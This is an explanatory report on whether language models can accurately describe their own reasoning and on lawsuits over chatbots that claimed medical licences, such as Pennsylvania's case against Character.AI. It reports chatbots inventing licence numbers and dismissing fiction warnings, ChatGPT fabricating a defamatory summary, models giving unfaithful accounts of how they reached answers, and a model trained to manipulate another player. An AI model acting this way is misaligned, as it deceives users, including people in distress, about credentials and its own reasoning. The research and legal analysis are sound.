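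The models may have done this by working out the answer they would give and then reading off its second letter. For example, a model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" could internally produce "Fuji" and reply "u". Outside observers don't have this advantage, but it only helps the model report what it would answer, not explain why it would give that answer.

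This explanation also fits the failures. The models did no better than a simple guess when predicting the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in their story, perhaps because such answers are too long to work out in advance. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama. It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. Whether an assistant gives way under pressure matters far more to users than the second letter of its response.

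Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out another problem with testing whether a model predicts itself better than another model does. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model may predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it so closely. The 21 open models they tested therefore included some that were nearly identical, such as versions of the same model that started training from different random numbers.

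One study measured which of two sentences a model prefers by the probability it assigns to each, then compared these preferences with the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has privileged access to its own workings, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or for a simpler task of choosing the next word. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

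The two results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and Song and colleagues did not. Before training, GPT-4o scored only 32.6% at predicting its own behavior. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that, after training, models explained their own internal processes better than other models could, though models were better at explaining other models that were more similar to them.

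Some evidence suggests that models also have an advantage in explaining their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps predict what it will do in other cases. The model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, including stronger ones. The researchers accepted, however, that a helpful explanation need not state the criteria the model actually used.

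### Habits and preferences that came from training

Another way to test self-knowledge is to give a model a new habit and ask about it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models on examples of behaviour, such as risky choices, that never described the habit. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking with significant accuracy.

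Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). All the answers about risk matched the behavior the model had been trained to show, as did 82% of the answers from a model trained to write insecure software. In a third test, the model had learned to manipulate another player into saying a secret word, and about 70% of its answers revealed the word.

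These reports are true, and they cannot come from general knowledge about AI alone, because the habits were new. But the mechanism may be simple, since Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced almost the whole effect by adding a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations. One of their questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" If the vector pushes the model towards risk in general, it could affect both the model's choices and its answer to that question without the model examining its choices. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, which suggests separate effects of training rather than one general ability to introspect.

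Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test that was closer to an ordinary decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, for example a Macbeth who was buying a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. The models were shown the characters' choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the models' weights from new choices they made and asked them, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute.

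The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training, the models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in its real weights (the square of the correlation). After further training on accurate reports, its correlation rose to 0.74, which accounts for about 55% of the variation. Even then, a customer who asked why the model had chosen one loan over another would often get a misleading answer.

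### Planting a concept and asking about it

In an experiment first published in October 2025, Lindsey, who also led the addition study, changed a model's internal state directly. He recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread", subtracted its average activations for other words, and treated the difference as a representation of bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into it, added the bread representation to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. The text was the same in every trial, so trials with and without the injection differed only in the model's internal state.

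A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was no, to check whether they made the model agree with everything. The model did not answer yes more often.

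In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 trials suggested any awareness of the injected concept. This version is closer to ordinary use, because users ask their questions without such an explanation.

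In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it called the word intentional if he had injected the matching concept beforehand. This is some evidence that the model has real access to its earlier internal state and seems to use it when answering questions about its intentions. That access can also lead to false answers, as it did here, since the model had never chosen the word.

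Other teams have since repeated the main experiment in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B. The teams used different settings, so the rates below show the range of results but do not rank the models. The Qwen and Llama rates come from each model's best layer and exclude incoherent answers.

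| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% or more | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Lederman and Mahowald found that the models detected injections much more often than they correctly identified the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever had been injected. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The reports also depended heavily on the setting. Even at a layer where detection worked well, an injection led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

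Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma detects an injection. By default, one group of features pushes the model towards answering "no". An injection activates other features that suppress this group, which allows a "yes". The base model, before assistant training, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Training on pairs of better and worse answers taught a related model to distinguish the two cases. But assistant training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts, which would explain why removing Gemma's tendency to refuse raised its detection rate so much.

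The prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%.

A "no" is therefore much weaker evidence than a "yes". Take Llama's detection rate of 31.7%, assume that it never raises a false alarm, and count every failure to detect as a denial. If researchers inject a concept in half of the trials, the probability that there was an injection after Llama has denied one is

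0.5 × 0.683 ÷ (0.5 × 0.683 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41.

The denial lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%. By the same reasoning, a user learns little when a chatbot says that nothing improper influenced its answer.

### Real self-knowledge or good guessing

Some researchers read these results as narrow but real self-knowledge. Macar and colleagues call the detection of injected concepts robust and argue that its mechanism is more than a bias towards saying yes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also supports this reading by identifying internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and where it says the change occurred.

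Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the most detailed case against model introspection. They accept that Lindsey's design requires access to something inside the model, but doubt that the model recognises an intervention as such. They added trials without injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "a manipulation of the text" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nobody had interfered. Both models may have detected only that something was unusual.

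Lindsey partly answers this with an experiment in which Claude models could copy a sentence and also name a concept injected while they read it, so they did not simply confuse the injection with text. But telling two pieces of content apart is easier than knowing where a disturbance came from. Singh and colleagues claim only that success in this kind of test does not establish introspection, not that models are incapable of it.

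The newest result shows that a model need not be able to examine its computation in general to report a disturbance in its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which. The model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. But the disturbance leaves an obvious trace. A simple statistical classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. When the researchers moved the disturbance to a later layer, the model's score fell to 37.7%.

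General knowledge of model behaviour explains why Claude says it adds by carrying the 1. It also fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. But some reports do depend on what is inside the model, because general knowledge cannot explain how a model notices an injection into its activations when the text never changes, or how GPT-4o reports preferences that researchers chose at random.

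Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as introspection. Lindsey asks mainly whether an internal state causes an accurate report. Singh and colleagues also ask whether the model represents that state as its own, as a person does when thinking "I was only guessing". None of the injection experiments tests whether these abilities extend to a model's ordinary reasons for its answers, which is what matters to a user who wants to know why an assistant recommended a loan. The experiments also used models that are no longer the most capable. Newer ones may do better, since Lindsey's two strongest models did best.

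### When the explanation matters to the user

Claude's explanation of the sum correctly shows that 36 and 59 make 95 if read as a justification, but it is false if read as an account of how the model got the answer. Someone adding up a bill needs only the justification, which they can check on paper. The false account is not material because it would not change what they do.

An applicant who has been refused a loan usually needs to know what caused the refusal. If the assistant cites low income, the applicant may spend a year earning more before applying again. If the real cause was the postcode, that year was wasted, and the applicant may also have missed a good reason to complain. Even if low income would be a valid ground for refusing the loan, citing it could still materially misstate why the lender refused it.

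Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude chose disturbed vision and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In this case, the explanation matched the computation the researchers traced. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about a poor appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis.

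A medical textbook would give the same explanation, so the agreement does not show that Claude introspected. The textbook justification is enough for a doctor who only wants to know whether the question is sensible, but a doctor who wonders whether the model gave proper weight to the blood pressure reading needs to know how the model arrived at the question. In the attribution graph, the pregnancy contributed most, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings, but Claude's explanation did not mention these differences.

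Older medical software could more easily show how it had reached a conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions MYCIN, a 1970s expert system with a built-in explanation system. MYCIN applied written rules and could show a doctor the ones it had used, whereas a language model has no list of rules to show.

A model can sincerely give a false account of how it reached an answer. Suppose Claude consistently answered that it carried the 1 when researchers asked in neutral words how it had added two numbers. That description would count as its belief under the measured definition that the Singapore Consensus uses, but it would still be wrong about how Claude computed the sum. Training a model to be honest would not correct this error, because the model has no more accurate account to give. The company therefore cannot treat the model's sincerity as grounds for believing its explanations,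 and needs evidence from outside the model.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also give confident but mistaken reasons for their choices, and a bank manager's explanation for refusing an application may be a reconstruction too. But a company can make a model decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision, which nobody can do with the manager.

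Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that changes a model's input to find out what causes its answers. In one test, Gemma 3 27B made an error in 26 of 30 attempts to describe a short piece of code. When the system replaced the parameter names "max" and "min" with "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The researchers could therefore tell that the misleading names had caused most of the errors, without asking Gemma or looking inside it. Three tools for reading a model's activations did not help another AI predict the results of such tests.

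Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results. The models became much better at saying whether a particular change to the prompt would alter their behaviour, including in kinds of cases they had not seen. Training them to explain in their own words why they had acted as they did gave weaker and mixed results. A company that wants reliable answers may therefore do better if its assistant says whether a different postcode would have changed the outcome, rather than explaining the decision freely.

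A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2. If an applicant disputed a refusal, a lender could afford to rerun the application with a different postcode and give the applicant the result instead of the model's own explanation. However, the test can reveal a cause only if a person or program varies it.

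## Chatbots that claimed medical licences, and what warnings can do

Anyone can check a claim to hold a medical licence by looking up the number, whereas checking a model's account of its own reasoning takes an experiment. In 2026 Pennsylvania's licensing officials checked such a claim by a chatbot on Character.AI and sued the company behind it, Character Technologies. Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with AI characters that other users have designed. A chatbot cannot hold a medical licence, so the claim was false if it was a statement of fact. The company describes its characters as fiction and says that every chat includes warnings to that effect.

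### The licence number that "Emilie" gave

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, created a character for himself and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he chose "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April the platform had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie.

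The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess if medication might help, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed that it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in the United Kingdom. When he asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number there.

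The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim* announced the suit. The complaint has one count, under the state's Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth as authorized" to practise it, for example by using a doctor's title. The department argues that the company broke the Act by letting the character present itself as a licensed doctor. It is asking for an order to stop, but not for money.

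Under this theory, the state does not have to prove most of what a claimant in a misrepresentation case must prove. The Act expressly makes it unnecessary to show that anyone was injured, and the passages the state relies on do not mention the speaker's state of mind or the listener's belief. This helps the state because the only listener in the complaint was an investigator testing the chatbot.

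The state still has to show that the company itself did the "holding forth". Character Technologies could reply that users create the characters, and might invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for content that other people provide. But if a user wrote only "doctor of psychiatry" in a character's description and the company's model made up the Pennsylvania licence number, the company has a much weaker argument that somebody else provided the number.

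Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports that Character.AI told NPR it does not comment on pending litigation, but said its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. The company also said every chat carries a notice that the character is not a real person and that "everything a Character says should be ...". Other notices warn against relying on characters for professional advice. The complaint does not mention any of these warnings.

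### What the bankruptcy changes

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the conditions they want any buyer to meet include removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or lawyers. The notice still described Pennsylvania's case as an allegation, and no ruling in that case appears to have been published by early December.

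A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against a company. Federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, although they generally cannot collect money judgments during the bankruptcy. Pennsylvania is asking only for an order to stop the conduct, so the exception probably covers its suit.

The platform may soon have another owner, which is a more practical difficulty. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the successful bidder for the platform and its AI models, at more than $32 million. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) had proposed to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims. Such a sale can protect a buyer from claims over what the old owner did, but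 it generally doesn't exempt the buyer from licensing law afterwards. If "Emilie" kept claiming a licence, Pennsylvania could sue the new owner over the new conversations.

### The same question on other sites

Character.AI was not unusual. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's test in June 2026 on ten other popular companion and role-playing chatbots, which it chose using online articles and message boards. A reporter picked a ready-made character or, where necessary, entered a description to produce a doctor, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

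Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", claimed five years of practice and gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances. The sample was small and the reporter was looking for false claims, so five out of ten is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter such claims. But the result shows that developers can build chatbots that don't claim to be licensed when questioned this way.

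Kindroid said that a model playing a physician makes up a licence number the same way it would make up a fictional patient's history, and that the model cannot search the state's register. Both points are probably technically correct. They also mean that any number the model gives is a guess, and that the company knows this before a user asks.

### A line in a story or a statement of fact

An actor who says "I'm a doctor" on stage deceives nobody and presumably doesn't violate the Medical Practice Act, even though an impostor in a clinic might use the same words. To distinguish such cases, courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the listener's position would have understood. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a man tried to claim a Harrier fighter jet that a television commercial had shown as a prize for seven million Pepsi points. A federal court in New York held that no reasonable person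 would have taken the commercial as a serious offer.

If a novelist asks "Emilie" for a licence number to use in a scene, the number is a prop and it doesn't matter that it is false. But a man who has felt empty for weeks might find the same character through a search and ask whether it is licensed in his state, because he is deciding whether to follow its advice about medication. If the chatbot gives him the same number and he believes it, the falsehood is plainly material, since he asked a question of fact and received what looks like an answer. Governor Josh Shapiro made a similar point in an interview published by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, describing the number as "really the authority" for the medical advice.

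The man's belief has to be reasonable as well as sincere. Although most adults know that software can't qualify as a doctor, some health services do have licensed clinicians answer patients by chat, so a user might suppose that one was writing or supervising the answers. That belief is much easier to defend than the belief that soft-drink points could be exchanged for a $23 million jet, though a prominent "fiction" label makes it harder to defend.

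The investigator's question about Pennsylvania also points towards a factual reading. A valid licence number from the reader's own state matters only to someone who is about to take medical advice in real life. The company could reply that he had created a character of his own before the conversation began, and that the description cast him as a patient. A court would have to decide whether he was still playing a part when he asked about his home state.

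A company cannot know whether each user believes a chatbot's claim to have a medical licence, but it can choose an answer that is harmless either way. Film-makers use telephone numbers beginning with 555 so that viewers who dial them don't reach a stranger. Similarly, a chatbot could give the novelist a licence number marked as fictional, or leave the role for one sentence when anybody asks about a real licence, with very little loss to the story.

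In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose thinking of every chatbot as playing a character, even an ordinary helpful assistant. That may describe how the software works, but it cannot settle what an answer means in law. The meaning depends on what the user has reason to think, so an airline can't dismiss its help chat as a performance when customers have no reason to think the fares it quotes are fictional.

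### When the user wrote the character

Replika's users create their own characters. The one that a Spotlight PA reporter created at first said it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it gave a false licence number. A user who gives a chatbot that instruction can't reasonably believe that it holds a medical licence as a result. For that user, the number is part of a role they assigned, so a misrepresentation claim based on it should fail.

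However, the chatbot can add claims that the user did not write. Many people tell a chatbot to act as a doctor because they hope for better medical answers, not because they want a story. Suppose such a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot says it has checked and they are. The user knows the title came from their own prompt, but has no similar reason to doubt that the chatbot checked. A role written by the user therefore protects the company against complaints about the title, but much less against complaints about claims the model added.

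The person who creates a character can also publish it, and later users don't know which parts the creator invented. Before Pennsylvania sued, 404 Media described conversations with therapy chatbots on Meta's AI Studio, some made by other users and some by the reporter. One chatbot claimed a doctorate and more than ten years of experience, gave a licence number and offered to guide the reporter through verifying it. The offer to help verify the licence would make the claim more believable if a stranger had made the chatbot, but the reporter would have had no grounds to believe the claim from a chatbot they had made.

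A user who made up a story for a chatbot to act out can still ask it a sincere question outside that story. If the user writes, "Forget the role for a moment. Is a real clinician reading this?", a false "yes" is a false statement of fact, no matter who created the character. Allan Brooks, who had not set up a story, asked ChatGPT a similar question when he wanted to know whether it was role-playing.

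### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI won the leading American decision on warnings. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read the document, according to a transcript quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Radio Host's Libel Lawsuit*.

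ChatGPT's statement about itself was true, but after further attempts it produced a summary of the document, which falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. By describing the contents, ChatGPT also implied that it had read a document it had just said it could not open.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted the company summary judgment on 19 May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent reasons for the ruling.

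The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating facts about Walters. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the central passage. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and had received repeated warnings about mistakes. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the information in that version of ChatGPT. He found the answer suspicious and established within about an hour and a half that it was false.

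Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. The judge again counted the warnings, this time as part of the "extensive steps" OpenAI had taken, according to the ABA Journal. Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

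The warnings were therefore evidence both of what the words meant and of how careful OpenAI had been. The judge did not have to decide whether they would have been enough alone, because Riehl's experience, his knowledge of the date problem and his disbelief also supported OpenAI's case. According to Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if disclaimers were enough to defeat defamation claims, and only limited lessons can be drawn from such a weak case. *Walters* is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts.

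Riehl's disbelief would have mattered in a misrepresentation case too, because he could not have relied on an answer he did not believe. But a test that depends on the reader's position gives a different result for someone who is not, like Riehl, a journalist checking a source. Someone who finds "Emilie" while depressed may never have caught a chatbot inventing things, and has no original document to compare with the answer. The Hamm court was considering ordinary customers when it rejected the idea that consumers generally distrust chatbots.

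The negligence reasoning in *Walters* also applies less well to claims about licences. The judge refused to treat a company as negligent merely for knowing that its model can make mistakes, because then no amount of care would protect it. That reasoning is persuasive for claims about lawsuits, since a model will sometimes fail to distinguish true accusations from false ones. But the correct answer to whether a model has a medical licence is always no, and a developer can train it to give that answer.

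Character Technologies also had notice of this particular problem. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked regulators in every state to investigate therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. A user-created character on Character.AI was still claiming to be a licensed mental health professional on 5 May 2026, four days after Pennsylvania sued, according to Lehigh Daily's *Lehigh professor calls Pennsylvania's Character.AI lawsuit a practical first step*. Aesthetify, by contrast, had switched off its chatbot as soon as it received a warning letter.

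### "May make mistakes" and "I am licensed"

A warning that a chatbot may make mistakes gives an average, and it does not identify the answers that are wrong. Let *r* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

*r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a user takes the warning to mean that one answer in 20 is wrong, and checking an answer takes $2 worth of time. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $40, so a user can reasonably ignore the warning on small matters. A wrong answer about psychiatric medication could cost far more, and a company could fairly argue that a careful patient would look up the licence. That argument could defeat a negligence claim. It is much weaker against a fraud claim, because a victim of fraud generally has no duty to investigate, and it has no bearing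 on the Medical Practice Act.

The general warning also understates the risk for this kind of answer. The user in the example would still give "I am licensed" a 95% chance of being true, when the real chance is zero. A company that knows this and warns only that mistakes are possible is telling something close to a half-truth. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *In re Facebook* (2023). It let investors sue over a warning that misuse of users' data *could* harm the business, because Facebook allegedly knew that such misuse had already happened.

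Character.AI's warnings are better than this. "Everything a Character says should be treated as fiction" directly covers a claim to hold a licence, and the company says the warning appears in every chat, whereas Air Canada's correct rule was on a separate page. An adult who read and understood the warning, then paid for treatment relying on "Emilie's" licence number, would find it hard to win a misrepresentation claim.

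The company's own model contradicts its warning. Every user sees the same label, but the chatbot responds to the question this user has just asked. Suppose the man in the earlier example writes, "The page says you're fictional. Are you really a doctor?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, that's just a standard notice." He has noticed the warning and asked about it, as a careful person might, and the company's software has told him to disregard it. He could still have worked out that a company's fixed text is more reliable than a character's reply, but the warning is now a much weaker defence.

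In *Walters*, by contrast, ChatGPT's reply that it could not read the link was specific, came when it was needed and came from the same source as the later false summary. A model's accurate statement about its own limits can be the best warning a company has. It protects less well when the next answer contradicts it, because a reader without Riehl's knowledge might conclude that the link had started working.

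### Whether people act on warnings

Experiments suggest that warnings have some effect, but not always the one users need. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in images, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. The study tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. These reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at both following good advice and rejecting bad advice. A warning that makes people more suspicious of all advice would be expected to have this result.

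Doubt expressed in the answer itself may work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People still accepted some wrong answers. The study supports stating the limitation in the model's own reply, although it didn't test a model that contradicts a company's label.

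Warnings in terms of service do even less. Spotlight PA found that sites other than Character.AI often put their disclaimers there. In an experiment published in 2018, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Nearly all agreed, and 98% missed both that clause and another about sharing their data with their employers and the security services.

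Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested successive language models on medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Some of the lost disclaimers may have been boilerplate that people had learned to skip. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced disclaimers get through to people who ask chatbots about their symptoms. None of these experiments tested a companion chatbot over weeks of conversation, where a user might see the same label thousands of times.

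### Children and people in distress

A warning that is clear to a healthy adult may fail with a child. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, if a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The attorneys general cite company records of more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny. Character Technologies has since stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. The states reply that the restriction works only for users the company correctly identifies as minors.

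Fraud law also considers who was deceived. In *Field v. Mans* (1995), the US Supreme Court said that whether reliance was justified depends on the particular claimant's qualities and circumstances, rather than on one standard for everyone. Someone in a mental health crisis could therefore have a stronger case than Riehl, even if both saw the same label on the screen.

The most vulnerable reader can't always set the standard, because then nobody could publish a story with a doctor in it. But a chatbot, unlike a book, often receives information about its reader. The investigator had described several symptoms of depression before the character said anything about a licence. A company can have the model drop the role when it receives such messages, without affecting other users' fiction.

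### Laws aimed at the claim itself

Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist* notes that several US states have prohibited the claim. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms in a system's advertising or functionality that indicate or imply that a licensed human is providing its health advice. The state's health licensing boards can enforce the law, and each prohibited use is a separate violation. "Functionality" appears to include what a chatbot writes, so a regulator would not need to find a false claim in the company's advertising.

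The boards do not have to prove that a patient believed the chatbot or lost anything. They would still have to decide what the words imply in context, so a company could argue that an obviously fictional doctor implies nothing about a real one. The law covers only health professions, so it does not apply to a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer.

In March 2026, Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill that would require chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person. The House had not voted on it by June. Such a reminder would contradict a character's claim to be human, but it would not stop the model from giving a false licence number.

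## How accurate a model's account of itself must be

A chatbot can comply with California's law on health advice by never implying that it has a licence. A claim such as "I can do this reliably" can't be governed by such a simple rule, because it may be true of short accounts and false of long ones. Even a careful company's model will sometimes make false statements about its abilities, so it matters how much error the law allows and how much does harm.

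### What a low error rate is worth in court

The cases differ in whether a company can defend itself by showing that its false statements were rare.

| Case | Kind of statement | Body of law | Fault required | Is a low error rate a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetify, Hamm (appeal allowed) | Doctors' qualifications | German unfair competition law | None for the order, but fault for a later fine | Not against the order |
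| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline's refund rule | Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care | Not by itself, but it is evidence of care |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Accusation against a third person | Defamation | Negligence or worse | OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it win |
| *Omnicare* | Opinion | US securities law (section 11) | None | A measured rate supports the opinion only if it fits the confidence expressed |
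| Workado (settled) | Advertised accuracy | US consumer-protection law | None | Only if the rate comes from the tasks customers bring |
| *Craddock v. OpenAI* (pending) | "Binding" signature | Negligent and intentional misrepresentation, among others | Carelessness or knowledge | Undecided |
| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies (pending) | Medical licence | Medical Practice Act | None in the passages the state cites | Probably not |

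Three false answers were enough in Hamm, and the court did not consider how often the chatbot had been right. A chatbot that answers 100,000 questions about its own functions in a month and gets 99.9% of them right still gives 100 false answers. On the court's main ground, a consumer association could obtain an order over any of those false answers that was capable of affecting a customer's decision.

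A customer suing for negligence would have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the false answer, and the model's 99.9% accuracy rate would help the company. In a fraud case, that rate would matter less than whether anyone knew about the 100 false answers.

The main remedy under the German rule is an order to stop, which makes the rule less harsh than it looks. Under the judgment that Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, a company faces a fine only for a culpable violation, so one that had done everything reasonable to comply could still defend itself if its chatbot repeated the claim. The court also let Aesthetify choose how to comply, either by changing its advertising or by having the two doctors complete the specialist training. Similarly, a company whose chatbot falsely offers to send email can stop the offer or add the function.

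On its alternative ground, the court said that how much prevention a company owes depends on the size of the risk, the importance of the interest at stake, the company's own economic interest and the effort required, with especially strict standards in health care. These factors imply that a model needs to be more accurate about itself when a mistake would harm the user more.

### When an error in confidence changes a decision

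A simple calculation shows how the stakes set that scale. Let *B* be what a user gains if the model succeeds, *L* what they lose if it fails, and *V* the value of not delegating the task, for example by doing it by hand. If the chance of success is *p*, delegating is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The user should delegate when this exceeds *V*, which means when

*p* > (*V* + *L*)/(*B* + *L*).

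With *B* = 100, *L* = 400 and *V* = 0, the threshold is 80%. If a model's stated chance of success is 90% and the true chance is 85%, the user delegates and is right to, but gains 25 on average instead of the 50 they expected. If the true chance is 60%, the user still delegates and loses 100 on average. The overstatement changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the stated chance and the true one.

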